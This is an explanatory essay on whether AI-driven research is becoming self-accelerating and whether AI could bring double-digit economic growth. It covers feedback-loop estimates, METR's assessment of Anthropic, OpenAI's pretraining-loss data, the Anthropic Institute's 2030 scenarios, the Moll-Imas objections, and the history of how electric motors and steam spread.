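With weak links, the case that otherwise leads to a singularity in six years raises output by only about 17 percent in the long run. Software could keep improving, but the economy would gain little from it while people did 95 percent of everything else. At 97 percent automation, the limit on output is so high that physical constraints would probably stop growth first. Weak links are therefore a strong objection to the 13 percent threshold, but a much weaker one to the claim that nearly complete automation could transform the economy.

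Davidson and colleagues say their result shows what is possible. Tasks that are hard to automate, physical limits on building computing power and the speed of automation could all change the outcome, they note. They also argue that the inputs to their condition are observable. Labour's share of income is observable, but nobody regularly measures the share of tasks that AI has taken over in each sector, and estimates of r for software range from below one to above one.

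### Limits on dividing up research

Even if AI did every task, another bottleneck could remain, because there may be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. A factory that doubles all its inputs can do the same thing twice and produce twice as much, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because it finds the same ideas. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that standard growth models leave out this limit.

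The idea production function allows for some of this waste when λ is below one, but it still lets a large enough workforce reach any speed. Trammell gives the example of a factory that builds robots. However many engineers it hires, it can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence. With a good simulator they could test many changes at once, but someone has to develop the simulator first.

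In Trammell's model, the tools for dividing and combining work limit how much research effort is useful, and the outcome depends on how fast that limit rises. Suppose AI does all software research, β is 0.8, λ is one and software initially grows at 110 percent a year.

| Doublings of the ceiling per doubling of software | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Infinity in 4.5 years |
| 0.9 | Infinity in 9 years |
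| 0.8 | Steady growth |

For the last two cases, these figures assume that the ceiling already limits research at the start. But AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and results without years of training. If so, the ceiling would first rise sharply, and research could accelerate for some time before reaching it.

Past growth in software and research staff doesn't show how fast the ceiling rises, because a shortage of researchers has probably been the tighter limit. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what team size extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

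## Is AI research speeding itself up yet?

Most conditions for acceleration depend on quantities that outsiders can rarely observe, such as the share of research tasks that AI has taken over. Cunningham and colleagues rewrote the condition in terms of responses that AI companies could measure, then filled in the best numbers available in September 2026. They concluded that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining, although the feedback seemed to be getting stronger. Two months later, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and OpenAI published data in which progress on one measure had sped up sevenfold.

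### A test made of three responses

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its steps:

response of algorithms to research effort × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above one. The returns to research, r, measure how strongly algorithms respond to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

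The paper measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, each doubling of training compute is associated with about 4.5 more points, or a response of 6.5 in the paper's units. If a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute, doubling efficiency also adds about 4.5 points.

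The response of research effort to capability is the hardest to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large it would have to be to keep the loop going. With r at 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which is a continuous rate of 1 / 6.5, or about 15 percent, per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

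The actual response looks smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 percent per point. At that rate, the product of the three responses is about 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

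### How firm the 9 percent and the 15 percent are

The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining. A 2026 estimate that covers every stage of development puts the gain at tenfold a year, which would raise r to 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7 percent. But research effort has probably also grown faster since companies began running many coding agents, and that would lower r. Estimates of r from other data range from below one to almost two.

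The figure of 4.5 points per doubling could be too high. Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic improvements help only in larger models. If the stock of chips stopped growing, better algorithms might add fewer points, and each point would then have to contribute more to research.

The fourfold speed-up is probably an overestimate, and it applies to people's work, not research as a whole. If that work makes up a third of research effort and experiments make up the rest, speeding it up fourfold raises total effort by only 59 percent. Staff also reported the speed-up for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 4 and the 16 aren't quite comparable.

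Averaging can cause an error in the other direction, because AI may have contributed little to research until recently. If the whole speed-up came in the last eight points, the recent response would be 17 percent per point.

| Assumption changed | Research gain needed per point | Research gain observed per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Better algorithms add half as many points | 31% | 9% |
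| People's work is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| The true speed-up is twofold | 15% | 4% |
| All of the speed-up came in the last eight points | 15% | 17% |

Two of these changes are enough to reverse the conclusion. The test also leaves out revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips, and efficiency gains in running AI, which let the same chips do more research. Both would strengthen the feedback. "Not yet" is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but it would not be very surprising if it were wrong.

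### How far people have left the work

AI companies have released several figures from their own records:

| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision | 1% to 26% | March to August 2026 |
| Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | low single digits to over 80% | January 2025 to May 2026 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 8 times | 2024 to spring 2026 |
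| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs AI coding | 100 times | six months to July 2026 |

The first row, from Chan and colleagues, comes closest to measuring the automated share f in the growth models. If it measured f exactly, the human share would have fallen from 99 to 74 percent in five months. With an elasticity of substitution of one half and plenty of machines, moving people to the remaining tasks would raise research to about 1.8 times its earlier level. But AI may also do work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as running hundreds of minor checks, which raises AI's share of the work without freeing people for other tasks.

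Because a share can't exceed 100 percent, OpenAI's hundredfold increase means that AI coding must have started at 1 percent of research computing or less. Its share may still be small. The figure also measures only how much computing OpenAI uses for AI coding and doesn't show what the company gains from it, although companies don't usually increase their use of something a hundredfold unless it is useful.

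Spending can provide a separate check on the 15 percent threshold. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the response of research effort to capability equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI, multiplied by the increase in AI workers that one index point is equivalent to. Older estimates imply that this increase is about 15 to 30 percent. To reach the threshold with r at 1, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI. With r at 2.1, a quarter might be enough. No leading company has published this figure, but Cunningham and colleagues think spending on running AI was still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

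### Why staff surveys can mislead

Estimates of how much AI speeds people up differ widely. Anthropic staff put it at about four times, while technical workers in a METR survey put it at 1.4 to 2 times. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment, estimates 1.4 times for engineering at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic some months later.

Part of the difference may come from what people have in mind when they answer. Suppose an engineer spends half the day coding, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. The day's work then takes 62.5 percent as long, so the overall speed-up is 1.6 times. An engineer who thinks only of the coding will honestly report a speed-up of 4 times. If people use the time they save on less valuable projects, total research rises by even less than the overall speed-up.

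Similarly, Anthropic calls its eightfold increase in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, on standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive.

People also struggle to give well-calibrated answers to these questions, as METR's earlier research had shown. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In another Anthropic survey, four of 18 staff (22 percent) thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its tools. If two people had answered differently, the share could have been 11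 or 33 percent. METR (2026) advises great caution with both the fourfold and the twofold estimates.

The surveys agree that the speed-up has grown, but they give little reason to prefer an estimate of 4 over one of 1.6. At 1.6, the return is only about 3 percent per index point.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

Progress is easier to measure than people's impressions of it. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

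METR estimates that Anthropic has improved its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did over the preceding year and a half, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate drops to 1.4.

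METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, the pace would have risen only about 1.2-fold without AI. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had said in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97.

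The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's pace of progress also doubled, but in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. These models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration in the best ECI scores to April 2024, before coding agents were very useful. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025 and was about the same size, so it could be the same one-time gain arriving later. The public data fit this explanation and METR's equally well, but METR also saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, so its guess deserves some extra weight.

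Even if METR is right, the pace can double while the loop is still below the threshold. Feedback of 0.56 eventually multiplies growth from outside inputs by 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. A doubling is therefore about what we would expect from the September numbers, and progress would still depend on more staff and chips.

Progress is still faster than many people expected. In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among forecasters. If an index point always takes the same proportional increase in effective compute, as assumed in the September test, Anthropic's growth rate has already nearly doubled.

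### OpenAI's pretraining record

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing between, fell by 2 percent a year in the first period and 14 percent a year in the second.

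Much of that ratio comes from an unusually slow start. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Loss has recently fallen only three to four times as fast as its average rate since 2022. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which could distort the earlier slope but wouldn't explain a break in 2026.

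If the break is real, accumulated human work could explain much of it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that came out around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used computing power that it previously couldn't use well. The timing supports this account, at least for the first model after the break, because most of the hundredfold growth in AI coding probably came too late to help build that model. AI may have contributed much more to the models that followed.

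The numbers in the September test give a rough idea of how much computing matters in general. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At 4.5 points per doubling, that growth adds about 10 points a year to the index, and a yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 7. The total, 17 or 18, is somewhat above the 14 points a year Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. On these figures, about 60 percent of progress comes from larger training runs. Companies pay for those runs mostly with investors' money, so an acceleration that depends on them is not self-sustaining.

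Loss also leaves out a large part of progress. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. By the conversion in the September test, those 22 points correspond to a 30-fold increase in effective compute.

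The opposite mismatch has now appeared as well. OpenAI's loss has departed from its trend, but the ECI and a second capability index, the MCI, show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). As a possible explanation, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional tokens while working on a problem.

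The loss data don't overturn the September conclusion, because they measure how fast models improved and the test depends on why they improved. They do make r less certain, because algorithmic efficiency may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If OpenAI published how much computing it used to train each of the 13 models, that would help show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs. For now, the feedback is probably still below the threshold, but by a smaller margin than the 9 percent figure suggests, since that figure averages over a period when AI was much less useful. Chan and colleagues also think newer systems are approaching the threshold, but they rely on the same calculation.

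### Fast progress on tasks that are easy to check

The September test treats capability as a single number. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version that separates narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which makes AI useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends only on narrow capability, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI became only slightly more useful elsewhere.

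For example, suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of points on algorithm design, but on other work the first doubling adds 4 points, the next 2, then 1, and so on. AI then never gains more than 8 points on other work, however quickly the doublings arrive. This could happen if that work requires data that better algorithms can't replace.

Algorithm design is a likely candidate for fast progress because its results are often easy to check. AI can practise on millions of attempts, measuring whether each program runs faster. Epoch AI found signs that progress is uneven across different kinds of task. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability when reasoning models appeared, but not on the fourth, which is based on a test called WeirdML V2. That test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training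 has not focused on.

AI research includes work that is hard to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's records of real internal work. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the forecast task length is 33 times the length in OpenAI's records and 41 times the length in Google's. If these figures are right, even the narrow loop could be weaker than benchmark scores imply.

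Some evidence suggests that judgement is improving too. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the 2025 models. Narrow progress could also become broad, because an AI that is good only at improving algorithms might discover one that learns new skills from very few examples, which would help with almost any kind of work.

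### Progress that comes in spurts

The feedback loop could also exceed the threshold for a time and then weaken. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each take half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. No matter how efficient AI makes that process, the run still needs at least half the original computing. Progress looks rapid at first, then stalls until AI can improve the other process.

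Some kinds of improvement also have a low limit. If the code that runs calculations on a chip uses half of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double the speed of those calculations. AI may well improve such code before it improves the overall design of models, because the code is faster and cheaper to test. A company could then measure a feedback above one for several months and be wrong to expect it to last.

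METR observed something like this in a public contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 percent gain in speed. An AI agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but it stopped finding them after spending a few thousand dollars, including the cost of its experiments. This result comes from a single run, published in July 2026, before the latest models. A better model can restart progress by finding improvements that the previous one missed, so sustained acceleration depends partly on how much further each new model gets before it stops finding more.

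## The Anthropic Institute's scenarios to 2030 and the case against double-digit growth

Faster AI research raises output only after people put the resulting systems to work. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) take AI's improvement as given and calculate its effect on American output, wages and jobs by 2030. In the most extreme of their three scenarios, output grows by 15 percent a year. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI's abilities to explode.

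The scenarios come from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people judge AI's effects. Charles Jones became a paid Anthropic employee on 30 June 2026, according to the author note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), a Chinese translation of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. But the scenario paper gives all its equations and parameters, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets anyone enter different assumptions. The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, and co-author Peter McCrory calls them "not predetermined" in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

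### From AI's abilities to output

The model splits work into tasks, such as contract review, and each task into single instances, so AI can review some contracts while people review the rest. AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers. The gain in productivity is roughly

labour's share of income × tasks AI can affect × share of those done with AI × saving on each

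In the substantial scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. The 0.45 is the saving in log units, which means the work costs 36 percent less.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
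| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

All three scenarios start in mid-2026, when AI does about 1.4 percent of the economy's work by the paper's estimate. In the extreme scenario it does 30 percent by 2030, so its share has to double every nine or ten months for three and a half years. In the modest scenario the share doubles every 28 months. Most of the difference in growth between the scenarios comes from how fast AI's share is assumed to rise.

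The elasticity of substitution, σ, is one half, so the tasks people still do are weak links that limit output. Output still rises much more than productivity, because automation makes extra capital useful. In the extreme scenario, productivity is 13 percent higher than it would be without AI and output is 32 percent higher, mainly because the economy also has 56 percent more capital.

### How displaced workers find new jobs

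As AI takes over cognitive tasks, employers need fewer people for them. Wages in cognitive occupations fall, but each year they close only half the gap to the level that would keep everyone employed, so firms also lay people off. The unemployed can look for work outside cognitive occupations, but in normal times a search there is only 17 percent as effective as one within their own group. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, since a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. Employers in the growing occupations also need time to advertise new jobs.

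| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cognitive work done by AI | 0% | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Output growth per year (continuous) | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Doubling time of output at that rate | 35 years | 29 years | 13 years | 4.5 years |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
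| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The unemployment figures are less reliable than the output figures because they depend on how fast wages adjust. If wages in the extreme scenario adjusted immediately, only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but their wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If wages hardly adjusted, 24 percent would be unemployed. The gain in output would be between 29 and 37 percent in either case.

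### Cheaper production and faster innovation

AI raises productivity in the model by making existing work cheaper and, to a tiny extent, by speeding up the discovery of new ideas. This table divides the productivity gain between the two effects, using the paper's equations.

| Productivity gain by 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| From cheaper production | 0.67% | 3.0% | 13.0% |
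| From faster innovation | 0.04% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The share of output spent on research doesn't depend on AI, so if AI makes the economy 32 percent larger, the research budget grows by 32 percent too. In the extreme scenario, the larger budget raises the growth of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year. Faster innovation accounts for about 0.3 of the 13.4 percentage points that AI adds to output growth. Because the returns to research, r, are only 0.35, even a permanent 32 percent increase in the budget would eventually add just 10 percent to the stock of ideas.

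This result doesn't contradict the models in which automated research causes an explosion, because those models depend on research improving AI itself, which this paper's model leaves out. Korinek and colleagues instead include any gains from AI improving itself in the assumed saving on each task, so those gains appear in the table as cheaper production. They describe their estimate of the innovation effect as a likely lower bound.

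### What American adults expect

In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. Korinek and colleagues converted each person's answers into the model's parameters and calculated the economy those answers implied.

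The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with output growing by 5.3 percent a year in 2030. The answers from the middle half of respondents implied growth of 3 to 10 percent. These results cover only the 3,259 people who answered every question, fewer than a third of the sample. The survey measures public beliefs about AI, which are weak evidence about how fast the economy will grow.

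### Moll and Imas on levels and growth rates

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) suggests growth of 4 to 5 percent a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Imas also has industry ties. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced him in an interview as director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind.

Moll and Imas advise people to ask how much richer the country will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. Doubling in that time requires growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth would probably rise gradually, and if it started at 2 percent and increased by the same amount each year, it would have to pass 7 percent by the end to achieve the same doubling. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent a year, which is almost exactly the extreme scenario's rate when compounded over a year.

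This exercise makes the size of the claim clear, but people's sense of what is plausible comes from a world that grows by about 2 percent a year, so it can't show whether automation would change that rate. Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth, and a textbook model produces it with ordinary-looking parameters. But they argue that such growth needs five assumptions to hold at once.

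### How widely and quickly automation spreads

Double-digit growth would require automation to be fast and to reach the whole economy. A company can release a better model in a day, but customers have to reorganise their work before they gain much from it, and earlier technologies took decades to spread. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Messer (2026) writes in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the boom doesn't yet show in productivity data and won't until companies stop cutting costs and start building.

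However, current data can't rule out fast growth, because the three Anthropic Institute scenarios differ by only a few tenths of a percent of output before mid-2026. Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027.

Double-digit growth may not require automating the whole economy either. The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with AI doing 30 percent of all work and without progress in robotics. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that rapid but partial automation could cause a short surge, though it calls the strength of this argument unclear. With σ at one half and unlimited machines, automating half of all tasks could raise output fourfold, which would mean growth of about 15 percent a year if it happened within ten years. The speed of automation therefore matters more than its completeness, but it is also the hardest part to defend, because the extreme scenario needs AI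 use to grow more than twentyfold by 2030.

### What people spend their money on

People would also have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce. Baumol's cost disease works against this.

Suppose half of all spending initially goes to automated goods, whose output grows by 30 percent a year, while the output of all other goods stays constant. If σ is one half, total output grows by 13 percent in the first year, 6 percent in the fifth and 2 percent in the tenth. By then, automated goods receive only 7 percent of spending.

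In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move to a "relational sector", where customers value a product partly because a particular person made or provided it. Moll and Imas add that messy jobs and scarce physical inputs could also hold growth back.

The best reply is that machines may keep taking over new kinds of work. Spending would then move toward goods that will soon be automated too, and growth wouldn't fade as it does in the example. The extreme scenario already includes weak links of the same strength, and growth still reaches 15 percent. The objection about relational goods is harder to answer, because a better machine doesn't help if customers want a person. But these goods would have to take up a large part of spending soon to prevent double-digit growth within 15 years.

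### Whether buyers and investors keep up

Moll and Imas's third assumption is that someone buys the additional output and that firms invest enough to produce it. Demand could fall short because the gains may go to few people. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. If displaced workers cut their spending and owners of capital save most of their gains, firms could be left with goods they can't sell. Korinek and colleagues leave out this possibility.

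A lasting collapse in demand seems unlikely, though, for reasons Imas and Trammell discussed with Patel. All output is somebody's income. Owners who don't spend that income on consumer goods can spend it on chips, power plants and factories, which is also demand. Governments can transfer income to people who would spend it. A recession could still delay growth if owners preferred to hold safe assets and governments reacted slowly.

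Investment is the more serious limit. The model's economy normally has capital worth about 3.5 years of output. In the extreme scenario it needs 56 percent more by 2030, or almost two years of output. Building that much in three and a half years would take roughly half of the country's output over that time, in addition to normal investment, unless foreign investors paid for part of it.

For comparison, *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts capital spending by five American technology companies at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of about twice that for 2026, which would be between 2 and 3 percent of American output.

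The comparison is somewhat unfair to the scenario, which has a single kind of capital that loses only 5 percent of its value each year, like a building. Chips become obsolete much faster, so they have to earn back their cost sooner, and a smaller stock can provide the same yearly income. Korinek and colleagues also argue that companies can finance computing power worldwide and build it in a year or two. But they acknowledge assuming more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. If capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns, the gain in output by 2030 falls from 32 to 21 percent, and the average wage ends up 9 percent below its level without AI.

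Potlogea and Ho reply that in Epoch AI's *GATE* model, growth becomes explosive near full automation even when it is slow and costly to invest and to move workers. This answers the objection for an economy in which AI can do nearly everything, but not for the extreme scenario in 2030, when people still do 70 percent of the work.

Investment could also fall quickly if returns are late. Today's heavy investment shows that investors expect large returns. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) reports that productivity may have to nearly triple to justify what the technology companies are spending.

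### Damage from cyberattacks

Double-digit growth also requires that AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy too much of the value AI creates. AI makes attacks cheaper, and an attacker has to break only one weak link. Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophic risks.

But a single attack mostly changes the timing of growth. If an attack destroyed 5 percent of output in a year of 15 percent growth, output would still rise by 9 percent, and firms would recover part of the loss as they repaired their systems. To keep growth low for a decade, attacks would have to cause new damage every year, even as defenders also used AI to find and fix weaknesses. Caution could have a more lasting effect by slowing adoption, if banks and power companies refused to connect AI to their most important systems.

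### Whether automated research has to succeed

The last assumption is that automated research makes technology grow explosively. It may be wrong because ideas keep getting harder to find and because research in most fields needs physical experiments, which better software only partly speeds up.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and that automating their work will produce a great deal of progress in a single year. Patel therefore expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Moll and Imas already accept an explosion in capabilities, so they don't need to dispute this. They disagree with Patel about how much such AI could achieve without faster laboratories and factories.

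Double-digit growth might not require the assumption of explosive research. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent, and faster innovation contributes only 0.3 percentage points of that. Explosive research would matter more for keeping growth that high after 2030, once the easiest tasks had been automated. It could also make the other assumptions easier to meet, for example by producing robots or cheaper chips. The five assumptions are therefore not independent, and multiplying their probabilities as if they were would underestimate the chance of double-digit growth.

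Moll and Imas also suggest that AI insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy. That may explain how insiders could get a forecast wrong, but it doesn't help show that they did.

### A wager and a debate

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 that explosive growth will come soon, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American output per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Because the comparison is with a peak, a rebound from a recession alone can't decide the bet.

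At these odds, both sides would break even on average if the chance of fast growth were 20 percent. Both sides agreed to the odds, so MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower. In the extreme scenario, output per person grows by about 16 percent in the year to January 2030, which is just enough for MacAskill's side to win. But Moll would win if growth reached 12 percent and stayed there, even though that would contradict his article with Imas.

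Forecasts of AI's abilities also differ widely. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* is a debate that Patel (2026) hosted in November between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent and expects superintelligence in 2027.

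Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so AI could surpass human experts years before it does all the work. Moll and Imas expect something similar. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The laundry prediction matters more for economic growth, because even the extreme scenario includes no rapid progress in physical work.

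## How long earlier technologies took to spread

Some people doubt double-digit growth partly because earlier technologies took decades to change how people worked. A technology's adoption lag is the time between its invention and its use by a given share of potential users. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the history of electricity to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison patented the light bulb in 1880. By 1900, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors drove less than 5 percent of factory machinery, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an article on David's work.

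### Electric motors in American factories

A nineteenth-century factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

Factories began using electric motors around 1883. The table shows how their use spread, using data from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982).

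| Year | Power from electric motors | Power from steam engines | Yearly growth of output per hour, previous decade | Change in output per unit of capital, previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 2.4% | −22% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 1.4% | −10% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 1.3% | −15% |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 1.1% | −18% |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 5.6% | +52% |

While electric motors' share of factory power rose from 5 to 53 percent, productivity growth slowed slightly. In the next decade, productivity growth rose fivefold, which cut the doubling time of output per hour from about 60 years to 13.

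At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Replacing the engine saved money mainly in small workshops, because a small steam engine burned about five times as much coal as a large one for the same work. Later, owners divided machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors, each turning an average of about 120 feet of shaft.

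The large gains came when every machine got its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work was done instead of along a shaft. Buildings could have a single storey and lighter walls, and a change in one department no longer stopped the others.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain the slow electrification of factories mainly by the cost of replacing old plants. A factory that still worked was worth keeping, even if a new one would have been better. Electricity also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914. When firms built many new plants in the 1920s, they could design them around electric motors.

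Electricity was one of several causes of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave firms a strong reason to use labour more efficiently. Ford's assembly-line methods were also spreading. Productivity growth rose in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the causes must have been widespread, but the timing alone doesn't show how much each one contributed.

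### Steam and office computers

Steam took even longer. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, yet in 1830 British industry still got as much power from water as from steam. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates that steam engines and railways together added 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Their contribution peaked at 0.38 points a year between 1850 and 1870.

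Steam power spread slowly because engines had to improve first, whereas electricity was delayed by the need for better factories. One horsepower of steam power cost a textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines then brought the price down to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. Waiting for the technology to improve is a much smaller problem for AI software, since its efficiency has recently doubled in months rather than decades.

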